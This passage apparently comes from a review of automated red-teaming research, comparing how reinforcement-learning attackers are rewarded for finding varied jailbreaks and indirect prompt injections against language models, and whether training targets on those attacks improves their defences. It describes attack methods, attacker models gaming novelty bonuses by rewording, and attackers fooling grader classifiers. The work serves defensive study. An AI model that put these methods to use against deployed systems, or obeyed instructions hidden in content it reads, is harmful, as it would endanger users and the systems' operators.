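The proposed replacement, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look better than the current policy, or a better action look worse. It relies on the agent's estimates of value, which are poor at first, so the most successful version phases in the adjustments. Over 20 runs, that version scored significantly higher than RND alone.

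In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns that agents that learn from stored experience can lose the guarantee. This happens if the training program recalculates only one half of a potential difference with a newer potential, because the terms no longer cancel.

### Why a tester may not want the guarantee

Suppose exploit A succeeds 60% of the time and exploit B succeeds 50% of the time, and a tester wants the attacker to keep using both. The tester adds a bonus of 0.2 for whichever exploit has been used less often recently. When that is B, an attempt with B earns 0.7 on average and an attempt with A earns 0.6, so the attacker has a reason to return to B. If the tester converts this bonus with PBIM, the attacker loses the 0.2 at the end of the attempt. B then earns 0.5 on average, and the best policy is to use A every time.

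When an attack is a single message, the first step is also the last, so the converted bonus is zero from the start. In longer attacks, the bonus can still influence what the attacker tries early in training if the training method credits individual steps instead of comparing whole attempts.

ADOPS doesn't take back every bonus, but it has the same drawback for a tester because it also prevents a less successful exploit from becoming the better choice. This protection suits an agent that has to drive a car or finish a game. A tester who wants many exploits needs a reward that changes the optimal policy, so that a new, somewhat less reliable exploit is worth more than another success with the old one. EA's attackers found their eight additional ways to score under such a reward, which gave nothing for a shot already on the list, however well it worked.

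## Do novelty bonuses widen the attacks that language-model attackers find?

Novelty bonuses make a language-model attacker's wording much more varied and seem to widen its choice of topics, but there is little evidence that they lead it to new strategies. An attacker can often collect the bonus by rewording an attack that already works, and most studies measure variety in ways that count this rewording as a gain.

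### Rewarding unfamiliar text

Hong and colleagues introduced this approach as curiosity-driven red teaming. Their attacker maximizes

objective = average of [R(y) − β · (drift from the starting model) − λ ln π(x) + B₁(x) + B₂(x)]

Here x is the attack, y is the target's reply, and R is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic. The first two terms are the older objective, a harm score minus the KL penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, which is larger for attacks the policy was unlikely to generate.

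The novelty bonuses, B₁ and B₂, compare the attack with everything the attacker has written since training began. B₁ falls as the attack shares more short word sequences with earlier attacks, and B₂ falls as its embedding becomes more similar to theirs. Hong and colleagues gave each novelty bonus a weight of 1 and the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01. At those weights, novelty can matter as much as harm, and the attacker receives the bonuses even when the attack fails.

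The attacker was GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. In one task, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and a similar model continued the text. In the others, it wrote instructions for models trained to follow them. On the film reviews, attackers with and without novelty bonuses drew toxic replies about equally often, but the bonuses made the successful attacks more varied. On the instruction tasks, the bonuses also raised the success rate, which Hong and colleagues attribute to better exploration. They scored every attack written during training, so these results describe all of those attacks rather than the final attacker's performance.

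In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained attackers with and without novelty bonuses against a GPT-2 model that follows instructions. With the bonuses, the average embedding distance between successful attacks rose from 0.03 to 0.36, while the success rate fell from 88.5% to 86.8%.

Simpler remedies worked less well in Hong and colleagues' tests. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the embedding distance but had no effect on overlap in wording. A heavier KL penalty made the attacks more varied but less successful. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random, added some variety but much less than the novelty bonuses did.

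Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier rated as toxic from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic replies. Sixteen people who tried for five minutes each found none. But the printed replies look more like mistakes by the classifier than real failures by the model. In one, Llama politely explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gives this a 94% probability of being toxic. A novelty bonus can evidently widen the search for the classifier's errors as well as the model's. People looking for real toxicity would have had no reason to try such questions.

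### Two problems with the original reward

Zhao and colleagues object to maximizing the harm score. A reply that scores 0.96 earns more reward than one that scores 0.83, although a developer would want to know about both. The score also partly reflects the classifier's confidence, so an attacker that maximizes it concentrates on the attacks the classifier is surest about and neglects others that also work.

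The DiveR-CT method turns the harm score into a constraint. The attacker maximizes novelty, but its average harm score has to reach a threshold, such as 0.7. During training, the weight on harm rises when the average is below the threshold and falls when it is above. DiveR-CT handles a penalty for gibberish in the same way.

The other objection concerns the growing history. Suppose an attacker has written 10,000 attacks and then finds one whose similarity to each of them is 0.2. After it has written 100 copies of this attack, the average similarity for one more copy is

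(10,000 × 0.2 + 100 × 1) / 10,100 = 0.208

The novelty bonus has fallen by only 0.008, even though the attack is no longer new. A count-based bonus of β/√N would have fallen to a tenth of its first value. Zhao and colleagues show that after t attacks, an exact repeat lowers the bonus by at most 2/(t + 1). Each of their runs produced 512,000 attacks, so by the end a single repeat could lower it by at most 0.000004. An attacker that finds an unusual attack early can therefore keep repeating it with almost no loss of bonus.

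DiveR-CT instead compares each attack with only the 16 most similar earlier ones. In the example, once the attacker has written 16 copies, the next copy is compared only with other copies, so the average similarity is 1 and the bonus is at its minimum.

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the methods until their success rates roughly matched, then compared the variety of the successful attacks.

| Attacker | Success rate | Wording diversity | Embedding distance | Effective number of different attacks |
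|---|---|---|---|---|
| No novelty bonus | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 76 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 110 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 84 |
| DiveR-CT | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 123 |
| Curiosity-driven | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 83 |
| DiveR-CT | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 128 |

The last column comes from the Vendi score, which is the exponential of an entropy calculated from the similarities between attacks. In a sample of 1,000, identical attacks would count as 1 and completely dissimilar ones as 1,000. (Zhao and colleagues' published scores appear to be fractions of the sample size, and the table converts them on that assumption.)

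Most of the gain in embedding distance comes simply from having a novelty bonus. At the highest success rate, DiveR-CT's further gain from 0.36 to 0.38 is smaller than the uncertainty across three runs. Its advantage in the effective number of attacks is clearer. DiveR-CT's attacks become only slightly more varied as its success rate falls from 87% to 49%, with the effective number rising from 110 to 128.

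Both changes seem to help. When Zhao and colleagues added the nearest-neighbour comparison to the curiosity-driven attacker, its effective number rose from 83 to 102 at a similar success rate, still below DiveR-CT's 128. When they ran DiveR-CT with the old comparison against the whole history, the average embedding distance rose from 0.39 to 0.41, but the effective number fell from 123 to 117. An attacker tends to do best on the measure that most resembles its bonus, so a single diversity score can be misleading.

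With fixed weights, the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate dropped sharply against stronger chat models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, probably because it could still earn novelty bonuses from failed attacks. DiveR-CT kept its success rate near the chosen level by raising the weight on harm.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the GPT-2 target to refuse the successful attacks, mixing each method's attacks with ordinary instructions in the same proportion. On three outside collections of harmful prompts, the target trained on DiveR-CT's attacks was the most resistant, followed by the one trained on curiosity-driven attacks. This result is good evidence that the extra variety is useful, because it doesn't depend on any measure of similarity. However, a wider range of topics could produce the same result even if the attacks used no new strategies.

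### Comparing bonuses under the same conditions

Small differences in training code can change reinforcement learning results, so separately published methods are hard to compare. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, built a benchmark that runs five methods on the same code. Every attacker started from GPT-2, trained with PPO and made 50,000 attempts. The targets, classifiers, batch size, learning rate and KL penalty were also the same. The methods differed in their novelty bonus and in how they discouraged gibberish.

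One of the five, CALM, gives its bonus after every token instead of at the end of the attack. The bonus is

1 / (ρ · d)

where ρ measures how common similar partial texts are in the whole log and d measures how common they are in the latest attacker's output. If a partial text becomes twice as common in both, its bonus falls to a quarter. CALM's bonus arrives before the end of the attempt, as a progress reward does, but it pays for rarity rather than for getting closer to success.

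Zheng and colleagues report that CALM found high-scoring attacks sooner than DiveR-CT did, but that its attacks were less varied. Both methods balanced toxicity and diversity better than an attacker with no novelty bonus. On a score that multiplies toxicity by diversity, CALM, which gives a bonus for each token, did about as well as the methods that give bonuses for whole attacks, and none scored above 0.5.

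These comparisons are less direct than the shared code suggests. Zheng and colleagues tested DiveR-CT's nearest-neighbour bonus but left out its other main change, a threshold for success. They also replaced random network distillation, CALM's original way of estimating rarity, with a nearest-neighbour estimate. Both methods treated gibberish as a constraint, while the attacker without a novelty bonus had a fixed penalty for it, so the bonus wasn't the only difference.

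The benchmark improves on how earlier studies measured diversity. Zheng and colleagues wait until training ends, discard gibberish, and score each attack by its distance from its neighbours in the complete log. An attack that was new when the attacker wrote it therefore scores poorly if the attacker later copied it. When they also used this score as a bonus, the resulting attacker clearly beat the others at continuing film reviews but only matched them at writing instructions. Because the same score was both the bonus and the measure of diversity, the win on film reviews is weak evidence that the attacks were more varied in any other sense.

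The scale of the experiments is a larger limitation. The targets were also GPT-2 models, and each attack could have at most ten tokens. With ten tokens, an attacker can easily change the topic but has little room to vary its strategy.

### Collecting the bonus by rewording

A novelty bonus fails if the attacker can make a familiar exploit look new. Suppose exploit A succeeds 60% of the time, a success earns 1, and a completely new attack earns a bonus of 1 whether or not it succeeds. If repeating A earned no bonus, it would earn 0.6 on average, less than a new strategy that never succeeded. But if a reworded version of A earns a bonus of 0.8, it earns 1.4 on average. A new strategy would then have to succeed more than 40% of the time to earn more, which is unlikely while the attacker is still learning it.

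*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in indirect prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material such as an email or a web page that an AI agent reads while working for its user. RL-Hammer, one of the leading automated attackers, trains with GRPO, and its developers tried bonuses for differences in word sequences and in embeddings. *PIPETTE* reports that the developers found RL-Hammer earned these bonuses by changing letter case and phrasing or by adding irrelevant text, while keeping the same strategy.

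Embeddings don't solve the problem, because they reflect the subject of an attack as well as its method. Details such as email addresses and account numbers can dominate the comparison between two texts, as He and colleagues point out.

### How much of an unseen attack can the collection explain?

He et al. suspected that successful attackers were collecting many attacks but few distinct strategies. They ran RL-Hammer and another GRPO attacker, PISmith, against two small models, each on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the combinations and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

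They then trained the target on each collection and tested it with three unseen kinds of attack. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection, the most successful of the three attacks worked on 19 of 40 test cases, compared with 11 of 40 after training on RL-Hammer's. In the other three comparisons, which used a different target or training method, the results differed by only one or two cases, and PISmith's collection did better in one of them. A larger collection of successful attacks therefore doesn't guarantee a better defence, but these results are too weak to show that it usually makes the defence worse.

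To estimate how many strategies a collection covered, He and colleagues used several language models in sequence:

1. A small model reads each successful attack and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out the particular task. An attack that combines several methods gets several explanations.
2. An embedding model turns the explanations into lists of numbers. A technique called sparse dictionary learning then finds 32 shared components, chosen so that a combination of just a few comes close to reproducing each explanation.
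3. A language model gives each component a name and a description.
4. For an unseen attack, the procedure picks the five most relevant components. A larger model, the grader, rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack, and the rating becomes a coverage score from 0 to 1.

The grader gives critical parts of an attack twice the weight of minor parts. Suppose an unseen attack has two critical parts and one minor part, for a total weight of 5. If the collection explains everything except the minor part, it covers 80% of the weight, which earns a rating of 3 and a coverage score of 0.5. If it misses one critical part instead, it covers 60%, which would earn a rating of 2, but the grader deducts a point for the missing critical part, so the coverage score is 0. An average score of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that the attacker has found 20% of all strategies.

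He and colleagues calculated this score after every 25 training steps, using all the successful attacks up to that point. The unseen attacks came from ChatInject, a published method. RL-Hammer's coverage levelled off early, at about 0.20 against Qwen3-4B and 0.35 against Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted downward after the first two checkpoints. The attacker that He and colleagues built, which earns a reward for new strategies, later scored higher than both, so the other two hadn't simply reached the highest score the measure allows.

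PISmith's downward drift is a reason to doubt the measure. Each checkpoint includes every attack from the previous one, so the collection can't have lost strategies. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies may dominate the calculation. With only 32 components available, many variants of one strategy could crowd out a rare one that is still in the log. Part of RL-Hammer's plateau might have the same cause. All of the unseen attacks came from one method, ChatInject, so an attacker could have found new strategies that ChatInject doesn't use without raising its score. Nobody has checked the grader's ratings against human judgments.

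The plateau is also only indirect evidence about novelty bonuses. PISmith uses an entropy bonus, which it reduces once attacks start to succeed, rather than a bonus for differing from earlier attacks. He et al. don't report whether RL-Hammer's optional diversity bonus was switched on in these runs. The case that such bonuses reward rewording therefore rests mainly on what RL-Hammer's developers observed. The coverage scores do show that strong attackers can keep succeeding long after their coverage of unseen attacks stops increasing.

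### Wording, topic or strategy?

The evidence that novelty bonuses widen attacks is strongest for wording. Without a bonus, the GPT-2 attackers ended up repeating nearly the same short text, and the bonuses stopped this. Larger attackers may not need a bonus to vary their wording. Tava's attackers kept varying theirs without one, even as their attacks became more alike in content, so a bonus for new wording would have rewarded something they already did.

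Some evidence suggests that the bonuses also widen the range of topics. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a safety classifier that covers more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT produced requests related to cybersecurity, while the curiosity-driven attacker and the attacker without a bonus did not. The range can still be lopsided. Hong and colleagues print nine curiosity-driven attacks on Dolly, a model with 7 billion parameters, and five are about sex.

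The printed examples give less reason to think that strategies became more varied. Zhao and colleagues print ten of DiveR-CT's attacks on its main target, and half ask for humour or satire, mostly mocking a group of people. Against Dolly, Hong and colleagues' attacker sometimes wrote an unfinished sentence, which Dolly completed instead of treating it as an instruction. That exploit works with many subjects, so an attacker could use it constantly and still score well on both wording and embedding distance. But these examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often an attacker used each strategy.

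Hong, Zhao, Zheng and their colleagues all compared attackers with and without a novelty bonus, but they measured variety by word overlap, embedding distance or both. Word overlap can reveal a change in wording, while embedding distance mixes topic with strategy. Of the studies discussed here, only He and colleagues' uses a measure designed to separate strategy from wording and topic, but it doesn't clearly compare attackers with and without the bonus. A direct test would apply He and colleagues' coverage score to logs like Zhao and colleagues', from attackers with matched success rates, and have people check a sample of the grader's ratings.

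## Can an attacker be rewarded for covering distinct strategies?

An attacker can earn a reward for using a new strategy if the training loop includes a way to tell strategies apart. Some designers give the attacker a list of categories to fill, while others compare each success with the ones it has already found. Both approaches have produced more varied attacks, and targets trained on varied attacks usually resist other attackers better. The main weakness is that the attacker gets no extra reward for differences the designer's measure can't detect.

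### Varied goals, each with its own test

Beutel and colleagues create much of the variety before training starts. A language model writes thousands of goals for the attacker, or converts an existing collection of harmful requests into goals. For each goal, it also writes a criterion that the target's answer has to meet. During training, another model judges whether the answer meets the criterion, and its estimated probability of "yes" becomes the success reward. Because each goal has its own criterion, an answer that satisfies one goal earns no reward for the others, whereas an attacker with a single general harm score can return to the same easy subject every time.

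The attacker can still use one trick for every goal, and Beutel and colleagues found that attacks stayed similar in style. They therefore had the attacker make several attempts at each goal while seeing its earlier attempts and how well they had worked. From the second attempt on, the reward includes a term for difference:

difference reward = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

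All of these attempts have the same goal, so their embeddings are similar even when their styles differ. To correct for this, Beutel and colleagues take the embeddings of example attacks for all the goals in a training batch and find the directions that these embeddings span. They then remove the part of each new attack's embedding that lies in those directions:

φ_style = φ − φP

Here φ is the attack's embedding and P is the matrix that projects it onto the goal directions. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, the first for the goal and the other two for style. The attacks (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so the second would earn a difference reward of only 0.1. Removing the first number leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0, so the reward rises to 1. Real embeddings don't separate goal from style this neatly. The example attacks have their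 own style, so removing their directions probably removes some information about style too.

Beutel and colleagues multiply the parts of the reward instead of adding them, so an attack with a success score of 0.1 and a difference reward of 1 earns only 0.1. If the parts were added, the attacker could earn a high reward for an attack that is different but fails.

They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, with three runs of each version. These are the results for drawing out unsafe answers, where a general safety classifier decided what counted as a success:

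| Attacker | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.67 | 1% |
| General harm score only | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate criteria, one attempt | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate criteria, several attempts | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, goal removed from the comparison | 0.48 | 79% |

The last attacker's lead in style diversity is partly circular, because its reward used the same measure. It scored 0.14 on ordinary embedding distance, compared with 0.15 for the attacker that made several attempts without removing the goal. In a second task, indirect prompt injection, the full method scored 0.62 on style diversity and the single-attempt version scored 0.56, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

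The separate criteria also worked less well than the table suggests. For unsafe answers, the success reward was the average of the goal's own criterion and the general harm score, and the attackers mostly optimized for the harm score. The single-attempt attacker met the goal's criterion 15% of the time, and the two multi-attempt attackers only 3%. This problem didn't arise in the prompt-injection task, where the criterion was the only test of success. Beutel and colleagues also report that results depend heavily on small choices in the reward, and that an attacker may learn to fool the grader instead of the target.

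A more recent method, described in *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reportedly finds 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest baseline.

### A dictionary of strategies already found

Beutel et al.'s attacker only has to make each attempt differ from its earlier attempts at the same goal, so it could reuse the same few styles for every goal. He et al. compare each success with strategies found at any point in training, using the kind of strategy dictionary that showed other attackers' coverage levelling off.

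For each successful attack, they store one or more records with the strategy's name, the passage that carries it out and an explanation of how it works. They build the dictionary from these records. The reward for a new attack is

coverage reward = success × (1 − coverage score)

Success is 1 or 0, and the coverage score measures how fully the dictionary explains the attack. A success that the dictionary explains completely earns no coverage reward, and one with a coverage score of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns none, however unusual it is. The attacker keeps its ordinary success reward, so a familiar exploit is still worth more than a failure. RAID, by contrast, gave its hockey attackers no reward for a known shot.

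He and colleagues standardize each reward separately within a group of attempts before combining them. Suppose all four attempts at a goal succeed, three with familiar strategies and one with a new strategy that has a coverage score of 0.25. The success reward gives no signal because all four attempts score the same. The coverage reward gives the new strategy an advantage of +1.73 and each familiar one −0.58. Training can therefore still favour new strategies after the attacker has learned to succeed every time. The same calculation magnifies grading errors. If the grader rates the familiarity of one of four equally familiar attacks a point too low, that attack also gets +1.73.

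The dictionary has to change as the attacker learns. With a fixed dictionary, the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and keep repeating that strategy for the full coverage reward. A dictionary rebuilt only from recent attacks would lose older strategies, and the attacker could return to them for the same reward. He and colleagues therefore rebuild it at regular intervals from all the records they have kept, plus new ones with low coverage scores. Leaving out familiar attacks also keeps thousands of copies of one strategy from crowding out a rare one. Between rebuilds, however, the attacker can still repeat its latest discovery.

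In 2026, He and colleagues tested this attacker on the same two small models as RL-Hammer and PISmith. Its coverage of unseen attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B, more than twice the level at which RL-Hammer had stalled on each. It also succeeded at least once on 71% of the task combinations on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than PISmith, and on 41% on Llama-3.1-8B, much more than PISmith. The attacker had an advantage in the coverage comparison because it was trained on the same measure, but the success rates show that it didn't lose effectiveness to gain coverage.

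### The best attack in each category

Another approach is to stop exploits from competing with each other. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, keep an archive with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick an attack from the archive and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak.
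2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to suit the new cell.
3. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
4. Show it to the target, and have a judge compare the target's answer with its answer to the cell's current attack. The attack that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

The model that rewrites the attacks is never trained, so small differences in success can't compound. An exploit that works 60% of the time in one cell has no effect on one that works 50% of the time in another. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the attacks in the archive worked. Two simpler versions did less well, one that wrote every attack from scratch and one that rewrote attacks only within their own cells. This suggests that a working attack in one category is a useful starting point for another.

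A full archive may hold fewer than 100 distinct strategies. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check in step 3, the success rate rose to 99%, but the search reused the same effective attacks across many cells. A measure of shared wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. They also choose the cell before writing the attack, so they don't check whether the finished attack uses the style it is filed under.

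Later methods change what the grid controls. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train several specialized attackers and reward them for producing the requested category and style. They report covering 27.63% more of the grid than earlier methods. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a method that searches over strategies instead of texts and labels each cell by strategy and encoding. This makes the results easier for a developer to sort, but leaves a smaller space to search.

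### Sampling in proportion to reward

An attacker can also stay varied without any categories if training aims for a different result. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, train theirs as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Instead of looking for the attack with the highest reward, it learns to produce every attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

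p(x) ∝ (harm score of x)^(1/β) × (naturalness of x)^(1/γ)

Naturalness is the probability that the starting model would write x, and β and γ set how sharply the two factors count. Suppose three exploits are equally natural and have harm scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The attacker would divide its attempts like this:

| | Exploit A | Exploit B | Exploit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
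| Maximizing reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional, β = 1 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Proportional, β = 0.1 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Proportional, β = 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

At β = 1, the attacker keeps using all three exploits, and its average score falls only from 0.6 to 0.51. At β = 0.01, the lowest value Lee and colleagues tried, it is practically a maximizer again.

Designers can't always keep β high, because failures vastly outnumber successes. Suppose only one natural text in 1,000 works, with a score of 0.5, and all the others score 0.001. At β = 1, only a third of the attacker's texts would work. A lower β suppresses the failures but also widens the gaps between successful exploits. Lee and colleagues found it hard to balance these two effects, especially against targets with safety training.

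They responded by adding a second stage. They saved every attack that scored above a threshold during training, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the saved attacks, giving each one equal weight. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model, this raised the success rate from 12% to 85%. An attacker trained by REINFORCE, a standard reward-maximizing method, reached 98% but wrote almost the same text every time. Its attacks also worked on only one of ten other models, while the two-stage attacker's attacks worked on all ten, with success rates from 23% to 77%.

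Proportional sampling applies to texts rather than strategies, so attempts can still concentrate on one strategy. Suppose exploit A has 100 equally natural wordings and exploits B and C have ten each. Even at β = 1, A then gets 83% of attempts because it has more wordings.

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that GFlowNet attackers still concentrate on attacks that are easy to find. Many of the attacks they print from one such attacker ask for a private person's address or location. The average embedding distance between attacks could stay high even when most fell into the same category of harm. Yun and colleagues therefore train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, restart the attacker from its original state, and repeat. The refusals lower the reward for familiar exploits, as the repairs to KataGo did, and the restart keeps the attacker from continuing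 to favour them. The attacks grew more varied over about five rounds, after which their variety levelled off. Training the target added only 6% to the running time.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame some of the narrowing on the training itself. A GFlowNet normally has to estimate the total reward of all possible texts, and a poor estimate can push it toward a few attacks. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing attacks in pairs. For attacks x and y, with rewards R, the error is

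[ln(p(x)/p(y)) − ln(R(x)/R(y))]²

If the attacker uses exploit A nine times as often as exploit C, the error is (ln 9 − ln 1.5)², or about 3.2. The error falls to zero when the attacker uses A 1.5 times as often as C, which is the ratio of their scores.

They also ignore pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because random variation in the target's answers could explain the difference. This removes the direct comparison between equally good exploits, but the attacker can still learn the right balance between them if it compares both with a third exploit whose reward is clearly different.

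Kwon and colleagues had each attacker write 1,024 attacks on a small Qwen model, then grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity. Their method produced 134 groups with a 93% success rate. The older GFlowNet produced 18 groups at 94%, Rainbow Teaming 33 at 66%, and a plain reward maximizer 3 at 92%. Groups can differ in topic rather than strategy, so the 134 groups aren't necessarily 134 strategies.

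### Who decides what counts as different?

Somebody still has to supply a definition, even if it isn't a list of strategies.

| Method | What the designer has to define | What earns no extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Separate goals | The goals and their criteria | A harmful answer that meets no goal's criterion |
| Strategy dictionary | How a model describes and compares strategies | A new strategy that the grader considers familiar |
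| Archive | Every category and style | A style missing from the grid |
| Proportional sampling | What counts as harm, and how natural an attack must be | A new strategy, unless it also scores well |

The problem is clearest for archives, which can record a failure only under one of their headings. The model that writes the attacks also receives those headings as instructions. An "other" cell would help little, because it would hold only one attack at a time and give the model nothing specific to aim for. Wang and colleagues' coverage figure has the same limit, because it measures only how much of the grid an attacker fills.

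*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attacks by how compatible their texts are instead of using a grid fixed in advance, so an attack outside any expected category can form its own group. But grouping by text may count a new subject or new wording as a new strategy, which is also a problem with novelty bonuses.

The strategy dictionary seems the best compromise so far, since it can add strategies that nobody listed and is meant to ignore the subject. But it replaces the designer's categories with a language model's unchecked judgment. All four methods depend on the judge or classifier that decides whether an attack succeeded. If it doesn't detect a kind of failure, the attacker earns no reward for finding it.

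### Do wider attacks produce better-defended targets?

Kwon and colleagues trained a target on each attacker's output and then tested it against the other attackers. This test avoids some of the arguments above because it doesn't require counting strategies. The table shows how often each attacker's attempts succeeded against each version of the target.

| Target trained on attacks from | Rainbow Teaming succeeds | Older GFlowNet succeeds | Stable-GFlowNet succeeds |
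|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 66% | 94% | 93% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 1.8% | 64% | 83% |
| Older GFlowNet | 0.3% | 4.7% | 23% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.8% |

The attacker with the most groups of attacks produced the best-defended target. But Rainbow Teaming produced a much worse-defended target than the older GFlowNet did, despite having almost twice as many groups. Kwon and colleagues attribute Rainbow Teaming's poor results against the trained targets to its fixed grid, which its attacks can't leave. Other factors could also explain why its attacks made a weak training set. A third of them hadn't worked in the first place, and the two GFlowNet attackers appear to start from the same small model, so those two attackers' attacks may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to range.

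Yun and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Their method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on their method's attacks. Across four targets and all the attackers tested, training on their method's attacks raised the average share of attacks resisted to 99.7%, compared with 91.0% for training on GFlowNet attacks. These averages include attacks from the method that supplied the training data, so the success rates between the two methods are better evidence.

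Yun and colleagues also used attacks collected against a small Qwen model to train larger models. Three larger Qwen models resisted 72% to 80% of test attacks after training on the output of an untrained attacker, whose attacks are usually varied but rarely work. After training on GFlowNet attacks, they resisted 62% to 71%. Effective attacks are evidently not always better training material than varied ones. Llama-3.1-8B, however, resisted 99.7% of test attacks after training on GFlowNet attacks, compared with 64% after training on the untrained attacker's output.

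A target can look much safer than it is if the test attacks come from the same collection as the training attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B on 12 archives of attacks and tested it on three others, where the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the trained model, the rate reached 39%. Training had made the model much harder to attack, but the same method could still find new attacks in the same 100 categories.

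The results most relevant to strategies come from He and colleagues, who added their own attacker's collection to the comparison of RL-Hammer and PISmith. They trained each target by reinforcement learning or by imitation of good responses. The table shows how many of 40 test cases the most successful of three unseen attacks worked on.

| Target and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | Attacks rewarded for coverage |
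|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The attacks rewarded for coverage gave the best protection in all four comparisons, although with 40 cases some of the differences are small. They also formed the largest collection, but size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because PISmith's larger collections usually did worse than RL-Hammer's smaller ones. He and colleagues say they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause of weak defences.

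In each of these experiments, the attackers differed in the range of their attacks but also in success rate, the kinds of text they wrote or how many attacks they supplied. A cleaner test would draw two training sets of equal size from one large log of successful attacks. One set would be dominated by a single strategy, and the other would be spread evenly over many. Both sets should cover the same goals, so that a difference in topics couldn't explain the result.

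Such a test should also check that the target still completes ordinary tasks, since a model that refused everything would resist every attack. In He and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before any defensive training. After imitation training, it completed 30% when the attacks came from the attacker rewarded for coverage, and 15% or 16% when they came from RL-Hammer or PISmith.
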